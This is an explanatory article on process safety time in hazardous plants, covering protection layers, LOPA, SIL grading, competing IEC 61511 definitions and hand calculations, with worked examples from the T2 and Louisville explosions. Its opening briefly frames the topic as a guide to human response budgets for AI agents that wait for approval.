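# Process safety time and automatic trips in industrial plants, and what they imply for human response budgets for AI agents

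## How a hazardous plant is protected and what an automatic trip does

Process safety time is the interval between a failure in an industrial plant and the accident that follows if nothing intervenes. Chemical works, refineries and fuel depots hold enough heat, pressure or flammable liquid to kill people when control fails, and their designers use this interval to decide whether a person or an automatic system should act. A person can usually deal with a fault that takes hours to cause an accident, but one that takes seconds requires an automatic shutdown, which engineers call a trip. People who deploy AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) face a similar choice. An agent that pauses to ask a human for approval needs a rule for what happens when no answer comes. The time it allows for that answer is a human response budget, and plant engineers have been setting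 budgets of this kind for many years.

### One upset, layer by layer

Chemicals in a batch reactor, a closed vessel, can give off heat as they react. Water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. If the water stops, the mixture can warm and react faster, releasing still more heat, until the pressure bursts the vessel. This is called a runaway reaction. One destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, on December 19, 2007, and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause.

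Several defences, or protection layers, normally stand between a loss of cooling and a burst vessel. The innermost is ordinary control. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the main standards in this field, calls the equipment for this the basic process control system (BPCS). IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) defines a BPCS as a system that responds to signals from the process and from operators to keep the process running as desired, but performs none of the dedicated safety functions. In the reactor, a temperature controller opens the water valve wider as the mixture warms. This corrects everyday drift but cannot restore cooling if the supply pipe is blocked. T2's control program injected water into the jacket at intervals, according to how fast the temperature was rising. CSB listed six single faults that could have made the cooling fail, including a supply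 valve stuck shut and a false temperature reading.

When control fails to hold the temperature, an alarm sounds and the operator becomes the next layer of protection. The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out, perhaps by opening a second water supply. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, passes on industry guidance that every safety alarm should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and that operators should train in it. T2's operators had no such help, and the procedures in use that day contained no instructions for a loss of cooling. An earlier version had told operators to fully open the supply valve and a manual bypass. The site had a backup source of water, but the operator could not access it immediately. At 1:23 pm he had a colleague telephone the company's two owners about a cooling problem,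 and the reactor exploded at 1:33.

The third layer is the trip. If the temperature reaches a set value, the trip point, equipment starts a protective action without waiting for anyone. The action has to bring the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard cannot develop, and what that takes depends on the process. Shutting off the fuel is often enough for a furnace. At T2, the operators had already loaded the ingredients for that step and sealed the vessel, and by then the reaction was supplying its own heat, so neither closing a feed valve nor cutting the heating would have stopped it. A reactor in that condition needs a more active measure, such as emergency cooling or an injected chemical that inhibits the reaction. HSE points out that active measures depend heavily on utilities such as electricity and compressed air, so one utility failure can disable several defences at once. HSE also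 advises against trips that reset themselves, unless the designer can justify it, so a plant that has tripped should normally stay down until a person restarts it.

If the trip fails too, pressure builds until a relief device opens. This may be a spring-loaded valve or a rupture disk, which is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure. Relief devices need no sensor or computer, but they must be big enough. In November 2024, a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. A valve in the vent pipe had failed in the closed position, and the trapped heat and pressure accelerated the breakdown of a sugar ingredient. According to the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the relief system opened, but it would have had to be four times larger to keep the vessel from exploding. The plant also had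 not set up alarms to warn operators when the reactor passed its safe operating limits.

The layers after relief contain the damage with walled basins around tanks, blast-resistant buildings, and finally evacuation and the fire brigade. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) draw the main dividing line between control, alarms and trips, which prevent the event, and the outer layers, which limit its consequences. Both of the workers who died in Louisville were in a control room 40 feet from the reactor, and the company had not built the room to withstand a blast.

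### Inside the trip

A safety instrumented system (SIS) performs trips, and each protective task it carries out is a safety instrumented function (SIF). In a SIF, a sensor measures the process, a logic solver compares the measurement with the trip point, and a final element, usually a valve or a motor contactor, acts on the process.

Purdue University's training slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, give the typical example of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them and can rupture if the pressure gets too high. Three transmitters measure the pressure. When any two read too high, the logic solver closes two valves, either of which can shut off the heater on its own. Because this voting requires two high readings, one transmitter stuck at a high reading cannot cause a spurious trip, a shutdown when there is no real danger. If one sticks at a low reading, the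 other two can still trigger the shutdown.

The IEC counts every device from sensor to final element as part of the safety instrumented system (SIS). A trip depends on this hardware as well as on software, so a trip with a seized valve gives no protection even if its logic solver works perfectly.

An automatic trip should not rely on the control system's sensors, computer and valves, mainly because the control system is so often what has failed. If a controller reads 150 degrees from a broken sensor while the reactor is at 200, a trip that uses the same sensor will also read 150. IEC uses the term common cause failures for failures of different devices that result from a single event. Its examples go well beyond shared parts and include a voltage surge, a fire, corrosion, a programming bug and human error. Physical separation protects against only some of these, so HSE also recommends diverse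 technology, which makes one design error less likely to disable two systems. It also asks designers to consider shared maintenance procedures and staff as well as shared wiring.

### Adding up the protection

Engineers need to know whether a given set of layers is enough. The usual quick method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which works in powers of ten. It starts with how often the initiating failure occurs. It then multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer, which is the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it:

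accident frequency = frequency of initiating failure × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Purdue University gives typical values. A control loop fails about once in 10 years, or 0.1 per year. An operator responding to an alarm has a PFD of 0.1, which HSE also treats as typical, and a good automatic trip has a PFD of 0.01. For a reactor with those two layers:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

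That is one accident in 10,000 years.

A safeguard is included in this product only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer (IPL). It must be designed for the specific hazard, be independent of the initiating failure and the other layers, reduce the risk at least tenfold, and be auditable. An analyst may count the operator only once per scenario, however many alarms there are, and may not count equipment from a control loop whose failure started the scenario.

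Multiplying the layers' PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. IEC defines two failures as dependent when the chance of both occurring is greater than the product of their separate chances. If half of the trip's PFD of 0.01 comes from its temperature sensor, and the operator's alarm uses the same sensor, both layers will fail together on at least 0.005 of demands. Multiplying their PFDs gives 0.001, so the real chance of both failing is at least five times the calculated one.

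A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliable a SIF has to be. SIL 1 requires a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, and each further level, up to SIL 4, makes the allowed PFD ten times smaller.

Engineers find the required SIL by working backwards through the LOPA calculation from a target accident rate. In the slides' distillation column, the controller fails 0.1 times a year and a relief valve has a PFD of 0.01, so without a trip an explosion would occur about once in 1,000 years. The target is once in 100,000 years, so the trip has to reduce the rate by a factor of 100, which makes it a SIL 2 function according to the slides' table of credits.

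PFD suits protective layers that rarely have to act. When a protective system has to act more than about once a year, engineers usually state its reliability as dangerous failures per hour instead.

### The time missing from the multiplication

The LOPA formula does not include how quickly a protection layer acts, and a layer that acts too late gives no protection, however reliable it is. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 works 99 times in 100, but its valve may still close too late to keep the vessel from bursting.

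People who use the method know this and deal with it by assumption. The LOPA slides assume that there is no accident if a protection layer "functions as intended", and they allow credit for an operator only where about 20 minutes are available before the hazardous condition. Akintoye and Harrow likewise call a protective system effective only if it responds quickly enough to halt the hazard it was built for. HSE makes the distinction most clearly by splitting safety integrity into availability, which PFD measures, and performance, which includes acting "in a timely manner". LOPA multiplies the availabilities, so somebody has to check the performance separately, and the result will look acceptable even if nobody does.

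The reactor calculation changes a good deal once a late layer gets a PFD of 1, as it should:

| Case | Operator | Trip | Expected accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both act in time | 0.1 | 0.01 | one in 10,000 years |
| Operator too slow | 1 | 0.01 | one in 1,000 years |
| Both too slow | 1 | 1 | one in 10 years |

In the last row the plant owns two working layers and has the accident rate of a plant with none.

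A protection layer may act in time on some occasions and too late on others, because upsets, people and valves all vary in speed. If a layer works with probability 1 − PFD, and a working layer finishes in time with probability q, its effective probability of failure is 1 − (1 − PFD) × q. For a SIL 2 trip with a PFD of 0.01 that finishes in time nine times in ten when it works, the result is 0.109, which is slightly worse than the typical figure for an operator.

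T2's rupture disk shows how even a reliable protection layer can act too late if its threshold is too high. Employees told investigators that the disk was set to burst at 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). CSB had the recipe tested in sealed cells, where the intended reaction gave off heat at about 350°F. Above 390°F, a second, far more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent, and pressure in the test cell rose by about 32,000 psi per minute. At that rate, pressure would climb from 400 psig to the reactor's rated 600 psig in less than half a second. A full-size reactor need not behave exactly like a test cell, but CSB judged that a relief device of any size set at 400 psig was unlikely to have saved the vessel once the second reaction had begun. The same 4-inch disk set at 75 psig would probably have vented the vessel during the first reaction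 and prevented the second.

### The three standards

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and it introduced the four SILs. Companies that make new devices for safety use follow it.

The IEC 61511 standard applies the same framework to the process industries, including chemicals, oil and gas, paper, food and non-nuclear power. It is for the people who design, assemble and use an SIS, and covers the system's whole life, from hazard assessment to decommissioning. It gives a framework for choosing a SIL but does not prescribe the SIL for any particular application. Although it requires designers to consider human factors, it places no direct requirements on the individual operator.

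IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers most of the operator's side of the problem. It applies to every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including alarms from the SIS, and describes how a plant should manage them so that they alert the operator to abnormal conditions and support the response.

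## How the standards define process safety time

Unlike LOPA, IEC 61511 sets a time limit by requiring each SIF to act within the process safety time. The standard measures this from a failure in the process or the basic process control system to the hazardous event that follows if the SIF does not act. Some engineers instead measure it from when an alarm sounds, and others from when the process reaches the trip point. For a single reactor, the choice of starting point can change the process safety time from 15 minutes to three.

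### A definition written for self-tests

IEC 61511 first defined process safety time in 2003, in Part 2, a volume of guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008) reproduces without changes. The definition appeared in advice on diagnostics, which are automatic tests for faults inside the SIS itself. In Part 1 of the same edition, which contains the requirements, IEC (2003) told designers to specify how fast the SIS must bring the process to a safe state, but that clause did not mention process safety time.

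The advice covered an SIS that is the only protection layer and has to work continuously, as the speed control of a turbine sometimes does. A dangerous fault in such a system leaves the plant unprotected, so IEC advised that the test interval plus the time needed to reach a safe state should be less than the process safety time. If tests run every 60 seconds and the plant then needs 20 seconds to reach a safe state, a fault that appears just after a test can go unnoticed for 60 seconds, and the whole response may take 80 seconds. That is fast enough if the process safety time is two minutes, but too slow if it is one minute. Part 1 made much the same comparison compulsory for continuous functions with no backup, again without using the term.

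It makes sense to start counting at the failure here because the test detects the failure itself. Most trips detect a failure's effects instead. A reactor's temperature sensor, for example, measures the temperature, which may take many minutes after a pump stops to rise far enough to start the trip.

The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, puts the definition of process safety time in Part 1, as clause 3.2.52.1. It ties trips to that time in clause 10.3.2, which lists 29 items for the safety requirements specification, the document that sets out what an SIS has to do. The ninth item is the response time each SIF needs "to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time". Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, went through the new wording in a Kenexis podcast recorded on January 20, 2025.

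According to a note to the definition, process safety time is "a property of the process only". It depends on factors such as the heat of the reaction, the amount of material in the vessel and the strength of the vessel wall. Using a faster valve or a lower trip point does not lengthen it. According to the same note, the SIF must detect the failure and complete its action early enough to prevent the event, allowing for any lag in the process, such as the time a vessel takes to cool.

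### A cooling failure, minute by minute

Marszal objects that this definition does not specify how fast the equipment has to be, which is what engineers need to know. His example is a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The events below follow his order, but the times are invented.

| Minute | Event (invented times) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The cooling pump fails |
| 12 | The mixture in the reactor reaches the trip temperature |
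| 12.5 | The temperature sensor reaches the trip temperature, and the trip starts |
| 15 | The vessel ruptures if nothing has intervened |

During the first 12 minutes, water keeps flowing for a while after the pump stops, heat then builds up in the mixture, and the temperature climbs out of its normal range to the trip point. The next half minute passes while the thermowell, a sleeve that separates the sensor from the contents of the reactor, warms up enough for the sensor to register the change. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) gives 5 to 40 seconds as a typical thermowell response time.

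The process safety time is 15 minutes, but only 2.5 minutes remain for the rest of the instruments. PTQ expresses the division as a sum:

process safety time = time to trip + available response time

In the example, the 15 minutes are divided into 12 and 3. The thermowell takes up half a minute of the 3, which leaves 2.5 minutes for the logic solver and the valve combined.

Suppose the trip opens a valve that injects an inhibitor, and the valve takes four minutes to open. The valve starts to move at minute 12.5 and finishes at 16.5, a minute and a half after the vessel has ruptured, even though four minutes is well within the process safety time of 15 minutes. Marszal describes the result engineers are trying to avoid as a shutoff valve that closes after the plant has exploded.

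He calls the wording of clause 10.3.2 "no good" for this reason. That is a little harsh, because the clause is correct if read as a deadline. The pump fails at minute 0, the process has to be safe by minute 15, and the four-minute valve misses that deadline. The mistake is to treat process safety time as a duration and compare it with the response time of the SIF, which starts 12 minutes later. This is easy to do because the clause requires a response time and gives process safety time as the limit. Valve manufacturers also quote durations, so an engineer choosing a valve will naturally look for a duration to compare with theirs.

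The correct test uses two intervals that start at the same moment:

SIF response time < process safety time − time to trip

Designers can change the right-hand side of this inequality by moving the trip point, without changing the process. According to the 2003 guidance, the trip point has to lie outside the normal operating range and short of the hazardous value, with an allowance for the system's response and the accuracy of the measurement. That usually leaves some choice. If the designers of the example reactor lower the trip temperature so that the mixture reaches it at minute 9, the available response time doubles from three minutes to six, while the process safety time stays at 15 minutes. The lower threshold will probably cause more spurious trips, because ordinary variations in temperature will cross it more often.

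The choice of what to measure can matter even more. A flow sensor in the cooling pipe could detect the loss of water soon after the pump stopped, leaving nearly all of the 15 minutes for the response. It would miss any loss of cooling that left the flow unchanged, such as scale on the jacket wall, so a designer might still want the temperature trip as well. The 2003 guidance warns against relying on a level trip to back up a pressure trip where the hazard is too much pressure, because the vessel might pass its pressure limit before the level sensor detected anything. The process safety time is the same for both trips, but the level sensor's time to trip is so long that the second trip may add no protection.

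### Three places to start the clock

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, follows the standards in measuring process safety time from the initial failure. Its glossary entry adds that the safety instrumented system (SIS) should be able to respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. Measuring from the initial failure fits well with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which also begins with an initiating failure, and engineers can estimate the time before they have chosen any instruments.

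Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, uses the same term for the time from the trip point to the hazard, because the initiating event "may be indeterminate". This is a fair objection to counting from the initiating event. A pump stops at a definite moment, but scale can build up in a cooling jacket over months, and nobody could say exactly when the cooling failed. A reactor can also lose its cooling in several ways, as the six single faults at T2 illustrate, and each may take a different time to bring the mixture to the trip point.

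Sometimes there is no failure from which to start counting. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes a robot that works outside a cage and has to stop before an approaching person reaches it. Engineers usually assume that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. They use that speed, the braking time and the response time of the safety function to calculate how far away the person must be when the robot starts to stop. If the robot needed half a second in all, the person would cover 0.8 metres in that time. The interval starts when the person crosses a limit.

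The cause still matters when the clock starts at the trip point. A reactor that has lost all its cooling will normally heat up faster than one that has lost half, so it will go from the trip point to rupture in less time. A designer who uses Dearden's clock therefore has to identify which cause gives the shortest time.

Akintoye and Harrow start process safety time at a third point. They quote the IEC definition, then restate it as the time available for action after someone or something has observed an out-of-control condition. In their calculations they count from the alarm set point. That suits their main purpose, finding out whether an operator could respond to an alarm in time, because an operator who learns of the failure from the alarm cannot use the minutes before it.

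They also use the result to set the response time of the SIF, and there the choice can cause trouble. For high pressure in one of their distillation columns, the alarm and the trip share a set point, so it makes no difference which of the two starts the clock. But an alarm that is meant to give the operator a chance to prevent the trip has to come earlier than the trip. If the example reactor had an alarm that sounded at minute 8, the alarm-based figure would be seven minutes, and four of those would have passed before the trip point. The three conventions would then give these results:

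| Clock starts at | Used by | Time to rupture (invented example) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump failure, minute 0 | IEC, EEMUA | 15 minutes |
| Alarm, minute 8 | Akintoye and Harrow | 7 minutes |
| Trip point, minute 12 | Dearden | 3 minutes |

How much the starting point matters depends on the hazard. Akintoye and Harrow's column normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, with a set point of 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose steadily, counting from the set point instead of from the beginning of the rise would shorten the interval by about 6 percent, because only 0.3 of the 4.7 bar between normal operation and the limit comes before the set point. In the sump at the bottom of the column, liquid normally fills 33 percent of the volume, the set point is 20 percent, and vapour breaks through below 5 percent. If the level fell steadily, the same choice would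 shorten the interval by 46 percent, because 13 of the 28 percentage points come before the set point. Neither figure includes any delay between the failure and the first change in pressure or level.

All three intervals are useful, but sharing a name makes them easy to confuse. A process engineer can give an instrument engineer a "process safety time" measured from a different starting point than the instrument engineer assumes, and the number alone won't reveal the mismatch. Even a safety margin does not necessarily help. Under a common rule of thumb, a SIF should respond in less than half the process safety time. In the example, that limit is a safe 1.5 minutes under Dearden's definition but 7.5 minutes under the standard's, and a SIF that took 7.5 minutes would finish four and a half minutes after the rupture.

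### Where the clock stops

The end of the interval is less disputed, but the definitions differ there too. In IEC 61511, the interval ends at the hazardous event. Analog Devices quotes a definition from Part 4 of the parent standard, IEC 61508, in which it ends earlier, at the time by which the protective action must be complete to prevent the event. EEMUA attributes its definition to Part 2 of IEC 61508, and in that one the interval ends at the event.

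These two endings differ whenever the process takes time to react to the protective action. Suppose the inhibitor in the example needs one minute to spread through the mixture and stop the reaction. The valve must have finished by minute 14. An engineer who uses the earlier ending gets a process safety time of 14 minutes, and one who uses the later ending gets 15 and must subtract a minute for process lag. Both should conclude that the logic solver and valve have 1.5 minutes. If the second engineer forgets to subtract that minute, the inhibitor takes effect a minute too late.

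It can also be hard to determine when the hazardous event would occur. A vessel does not necessarily burst at the pressure stamped on it, and its actual burst pressure is uncertain. Akintoye and Harrow therefore assume that the event occurs when the process reaches the design limit of the equipment. PTQ does the same, except that for liquid level the end point is a completely full or completely empty vessel. Because sound equipment should survive at least up to its design limit, this convention normally underestimates the process safety time, which is safer than overestimating it.

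Dearden also corrects the other end of his interval. A trip has a setting tolerance, so it may act slightly after the process has passed the nominal trip point. He subtracts this potential trip delay before comparing the remaining time with the response time. If the tolerance in the example were equivalent to 15 seconds, the three minutes would shrink to 2.75 minutes before accounting for the thermowell's delay.

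ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a concept similar to process safety time, called the fault tolerant time interval. It also has separate terms for the time taken to detect a fault and the time taken to handle it. Analog Devices matches these to the test interval and the total response time in industrial systems. Of all these terms, IEC 61508 defines only process safety time.

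### The plan for a new term

The second part of process safety time has several names. PTQ calls it the available SIF response time, or the independent protective function safety time (IPF-ST). Marszal uses maximum equipment response time (MERT), a concept he says IEC's machinery standard already uses.

These names are not quite interchangeable. PTQ starts the interval when the process reaches the trip point and counts the sensing element's delay as part of the response. Marszal starts it when the inside of the thermowell is hot enough to trigger the trip. In the pump example, the IPF-ST is therefore three minutes and the MERT is 2.5. Either limit works if the engineer measures the SIF's response from the same moment. It is risky to combine the three-minute limit with a test in which a technician feeds an electrical signal into the transmitter and times the valve, because that test leaves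 out the thermowell's 30-second delay. A SIF that took 2 minutes 50 seconds in the test would pass but finish 20 seconds late in a real upset.

In January 2025 the IEC 61511 committee was planning to put MERT into the next edition of the standard. Marszal said the members had discussed it at length at a meeting in Houston in late 2024. Under the plan he described, MERT would replace process safety time in the requirement of clause 10.3.2, and IEC would expand its discussion of the subject in Part 2.

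It is less clear whether the committee will keep the term "process safety time". According to the podcast's written summary, the committee is "retiring it altogether". In the recording, Marszal first says that the committee had to abandon the term, then corrects himself and says it will stay because so many people use it. His own words are better evidence than the summary, and they make sense if process safety time stays among the definitions while MERT becomes the limit on the equipment. But he was describing a draft, and the committee may have changed its mind since.

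Marszal expected the new edition in 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by the middle of the year. The complete set of the standard that IEC (2026) issued on February 13 still contained the 2016 editions of Parts 1, 2 and 3, with a 2017 amendment to Part 1. VDE Verlag's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026) dates the set June 30, but lists the same length, 1,411 pages, as Intertek Inform's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026) does for the February version. A new edition of any part would almost certainly have changed the page count. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of the parent standard.

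Meanwhile, guidance on the current text continues to appear. EEMUA's *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (Publication 222, 2025) includes a section of about four pages on potential issues with Part 1.

An engineer who writes a specification under the 2016 edition can avoid most of the confusion by stating when each interval starts and ends. For the example reactor, the entry could read "process safety time 15 minutes, from pump failure to rupture; available response time 3 minutes, from the mixture reaching the trip temperature to rupture; thermowell lag 30 seconds, included in the 3 minutes". Marszal would also give the sensor, the logic solver and the valve separate time limits, because the valve supplier needs to know how fast the valve must move, which a total does not show.

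## Hand calculation of process safety time

An engineer can often work out the times for such a specification with one division. It needs a variable that follows the hazard closely, such as the level in a tank or the pressure in a vessel. The time is the distance the variable has to travel, divided by how fast it moves:

time = (hazardous value − starting value) ÷ rate of change

The calculation gives the process safety time if it starts from the variable's normal value, provided the variable begins to move as soon as the failure occurs, and the available response time if it starts from the trip point. Akintoye and Harrow start from the upper limit of normal operating pressure in one place and from the alarm set point elsewhere. The upper limit is a sensible starting point for process safety time because the process could be anywhere in its normal range when something fails.

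The arithmetic is easy, but Barnard and Creel (2015) warn in *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis* that the estimate is more complex than it looks and that engineers often defer it. Most of the work is finding a realistic rate and choosing the start and end points.

### Finding the rate

The rate comes from a balance of what enters the equipment and what leaves it. For a liquid, the difference between inflow and outflow has to accumulate in the vessel:

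rate of rise = (inflow − outflow) ÷ cross-sectional area

Consider an upright drum that is 2 m across and 5 m tall, with a cross-section of 3.14 square metres. If it gains 1 cubic metre of liquid a minute, the level rises 0.318 m a minute. From the normal level of 2.5 m, the liquid has another 2.5 m to rise, so the drum is full after 2.5 ÷ 0.318, or 7.9 minutes. If the trip is set at 3.5 m, 4.7 minutes remain when it starts.

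If the same drum lies on its side, an estimate based on the initial rate of level rise is too long. When the drum is half full, the liquid surface measures 2 m by 5 m, so the level rises 0.1 m a minute and has 1 m to go. At that rate, filling would take 10 minutes, but the level rises faster as the surface narrows towards the top. The empty half holds 7.9 cubic metres, so the drum is full after 7.9 minutes, the same as when upright.

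Calculating with volumes or masses is safer in such cases. In *Process Safety Time (PST)*, a Chevron Thailand presentation, Soponpalarom (2026) divides the difference in inventory between the safe and hazardous limits by the maximum credible net inflow. This also works for gas. At constant temperature, raising the pressure in a 10-cubic-metre vessel from 10 to 15 bar takes as much gas as would fill 50 cubic metres at 1 bar. If a control valve sticks open and inflow exceeds outflow by 5 cubic metres a second, measured at 1 bar, the pressure reaches 15 bar in 10 seconds.

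Temperature requires an energy balance instead:

rate of temperature rise = net heat input ÷ (mass × heat capacity)

The heat capacity is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Vestal and Falin's *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications* treats overfilling, high pressure from abnormal heating, and high temperature as separate problems because no single method suits all three.

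### Choosing the end point

Engineers usually use the design limit in the calculation because they don't know the bursting pressure, and this can leave a large margin. *Chemical Hazard Engineering Fundamentals (CHEF) Q&A*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, calls it reasonable to assume that a vessel could rupture at 1.5 to 2 times its maximum allowable working pressure. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 6 bar, has a limit of 10 bar and gains 1 bar a minute after a failure. It reaches the limit in 4 minutes, but on that assumption it would burst after 9 to 14 minutes. The engineer should still use 4 minutes, since a gasket or a corroded pipe may fail well before the vessel does.

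Temperature limits can leave even more margin. In the refinery steam system that PTQ describes, the existing carbon steel pipes have a design temperature of 280 °C. Exceeding it weakens the steel, but only prolonged overheating would cause irreversible damage.

Sometimes the calculation should stop before the design limit. Akintoye and Harrow also allow an end point after which nobody can reliably prevent the hazard. In a reactor this may be the temperature of no return, above which the reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. A trip that restores ordinary cooling has to finish before the mixture gets that hot, even if the vessel could withstand another 50 degrees. Injecting an inhibitor might still work later, so the end point can depend on the protective action. Varga and Abonyi found this in *Novel Method for the Determination of Process Safety Time*, using a simulated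 reactor that became unstable at 128 seconds. Cutting off one ingredient worked up to 90 seconds, and cutting off the other worked up to 127.

### A straight line through a runaway

Dividing by a rate works only if the rate stays roughly constant. In a runaway reaction the rate rises, so dividing by the initial rate overestimates the time available. Suppose that after a cooling failure a mixture at 80 °C heats itself by 1 degree a minute, and that this rate doubles with every 10-degree rise. If the vessel's limit is 120 °C, dividing the 40-degree margin by the initial rate gives an overestimate of 40 minutes.

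To get the right answer, the engineer has to let the rate depend on the temperature T:

rate(T) = 2^((T − 80)/10) degrees per minute

Each small step in temperature, dT, takes a time of dT ÷ rate(T). Adding up all the steps from 80 to 120 °C gives an integral:

t = ∫₈₀¹²⁰ 2^(−(T − 80)/10) dT = (10 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−4)) = 14.43 × 0.9375 ≈ 13.5 minutes

The straight line overestimates the process safety time by a factor of three. Splitting the integral into steps of 10 degrees shows where the time goes:

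| Temperature | Rate at the start of the step | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 to 90 °C | 1 degree a minute | 7.2 minutes |
| 90 to 100 °C | 2 degrees a minute | 3.6 minutes |
| 100 to 110 °C | 4 degrees a minute | 1.8 minutes |
| 110 to 120 °C | 8 degrees a minute | 0.9 minutes |

More than half the time passes during the first 10 degrees of the rise, when the upset still looks mild. A trip at 100 °C has only 2.7 minutes to work. The original straight-line estimate was 20 minutes, and even using the rate at the trip point, 4 degrees a minute, would give 5. Lowering the trip to 90 °C would raise the available time to 6.3 minutes.

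The margin in the design limit also provides less time. If the vessel could survive to 140 °C, the extra 20 degrees would add about 40 seconds. T2's rupture disk lost its margin in the same way.

For a quick, conservative estimate, an engineer can divide the temperature rise by the fastest heating rate in the range. At 120 °C the mixture heats by 16 degrees a minute, which gives 2.5 minutes for the whole rise. The true answer lies between 2.5 and 40 minutes, so if the trip needs only one minute from the first sign of heating, the engineer doesn't need to integrate.

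There is also a shortcut for the integral. CCPS's *CHEF Manual* (2020), from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety, estimates the time until the reaction reaches its maximum rate as:

t = R × T₀² ÷ (q₀ × E)

Here R is the gas constant, T₀ the starting temperature in kelvin, q₀ the heating rate at that temperature, and E the activation energy, which sets how steeply the reaction speeds up with temperature. For the example, the formula gives about 14 minutes. This is close to the 13.5 minutes for reaching 120 °C because the mixture passes quickly through temperatures above 120 °C.

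AIChE gives 25 to 30 kilocalories per mole as a typical activation energy and says this roughly doubles the reaction rate every 10 degrees. That is about right near 150 °C, but at 80 °C the same energies multiply the rate by about 2.7 to 3.2, and the CCPS formula then gives 8 to 10 minutes instead of 14. An engineer who has measured data for the actual reaction should use it instead of the doubling rule.

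The formula assumes that no heat escapes and that the reaction does not slow down as it uses up its ingredients. Both assumptions make the calculated time too short, which errs on the safe side. CCPS warns against using the formula for autocatalytic reactions, such as the reaction of a monomer (a building block for plastics) that contains an inhibitor. These reactions can go a long time with almost no heating and then accelerate, so the initial heating rate is a poor guide to later heating.

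### Heat that goes into the metal

Hand calculations can also underestimate the process safety time, often because they leave out the steel, which has to warm up along with the contents.

Suppose a heater sticks on and puts 200 kilowatts, or 12,000 kilojoules a minute, into a vessel holding 1,000 kg of oil. Warming the oil by one degree takes 2,000 kilojoules, so the oil alone would warm by 6 degrees a minute. The vessel's 2,000 kg of steel takes another 1,000 kilojoules per degree. If the steel warms at the same rate as the oil, both warm by 4 degrees a minute. A rise from 100 to 160 °C then takes 15 minutes, compared with 10 for the oil alone.

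The effect is much larger when the contents are a gas, because gas holds much less heat than the pipe around it. In PTQ's simulation of a total loss of the spray water that cools the steam, the steam passed 280 °C after 6 seconds, while the pipe wall at the point of concern took 5 minutes and 6 seconds. Some of the difference comes from heat lost to the surroundings. An engineer who assumed the pipe was always as hot as the steam would conclude that no practical valve could protect the pipe.

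Underestimating the process safety time can lead a designer to choose a lower trip point, which causes more spurious trips, or a faster valve than the plant needs. Dearden notes that overly conservative specifications can make the design needlessly difficult.

It matters which piece of metal absorbs the heat, though. In a fired heater, where burners heat a fluid flowing through tubes, the tubes are the part that fails if the flow stops. Engineers usually treat heat transfer in these heaters as steady, but Ahamad, Thakur and colleagues (2017) point out in *Estimating Fired Heater Coils Safety Time using Transient Analysis* that a loss of flow needs a calculation that follows the tube temperature over time.

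### Choosing the worst case

The shortest credible time has to govern the design. In the upright drum, suppose 2 cubic metres a minute normally flow in and out. The original example would then be a feed valve that opens too far and raises the inflow to 3. Other failures fill the drum faster:

| Failure | Net gain per minute | Normal level to full | Trip point to full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed valve opens too far | 1 cubic metre | 7.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
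| Outlet pump stops | 2 cubic metres | 3.9 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Both | 3 cubic metres | 2.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

The last row assumes that both failures coincide. To decide whether to include it, the designer can follow AIChE's advice and ask whether the failures are related, or whether one could go unnoticed before the other occurs. If one power failure could stop the pump and open the valve, the designer should use 1.6 minutes. If the two failures are independent and staff would quickly notice either, 2.4 minutes is more reasonable.

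The starting level matters less than the flow. If the level rises as high as 3 m in normal operation, the process safety time in the first row falls from 7.9 to 6.3 minutes, but the time after the trip is still 4.7 minutes.

For a heater that sticks on, the worst case is usually the smallest inventory, because half the mass heats up twice as fast. Start-up needs a separate calculation because a vessel may be nearly empty or its outlet may still be closed. Operators often control a reaction by adding one ingredient slowly, so that it reacts as it arrives. CCPS warns that a cold or poorly mixed reactor lets this ingredient accumulate, and it can later react all at once.

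Assuming the smallest inventory and the highest flow as the worst case can be wrong for a runaway. A small inventory may be safer because a large, insulated vessel loses heat less easily than a small one. CCPS says the temperature of no return can be 50 degrees or more higher in small equipment. A lower flow can also be worse. In Varga and Abonyi's simulations, cutting one feed by a third brought the instability forward from 128 to 118 seconds.

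Worst cases also go out of date. If a plant fits a larger feed valve to raise production, for instance, the flow will be higher when the valve sticks open, and engineers have to recalculate the process safety time. Soponpalarom lists a misapplied worst case and outdated assumptions among the common pitfalls, and reports multiple cases in which the process safety time was shorter than the safeguard's response time.

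### When a hand calculation is enough

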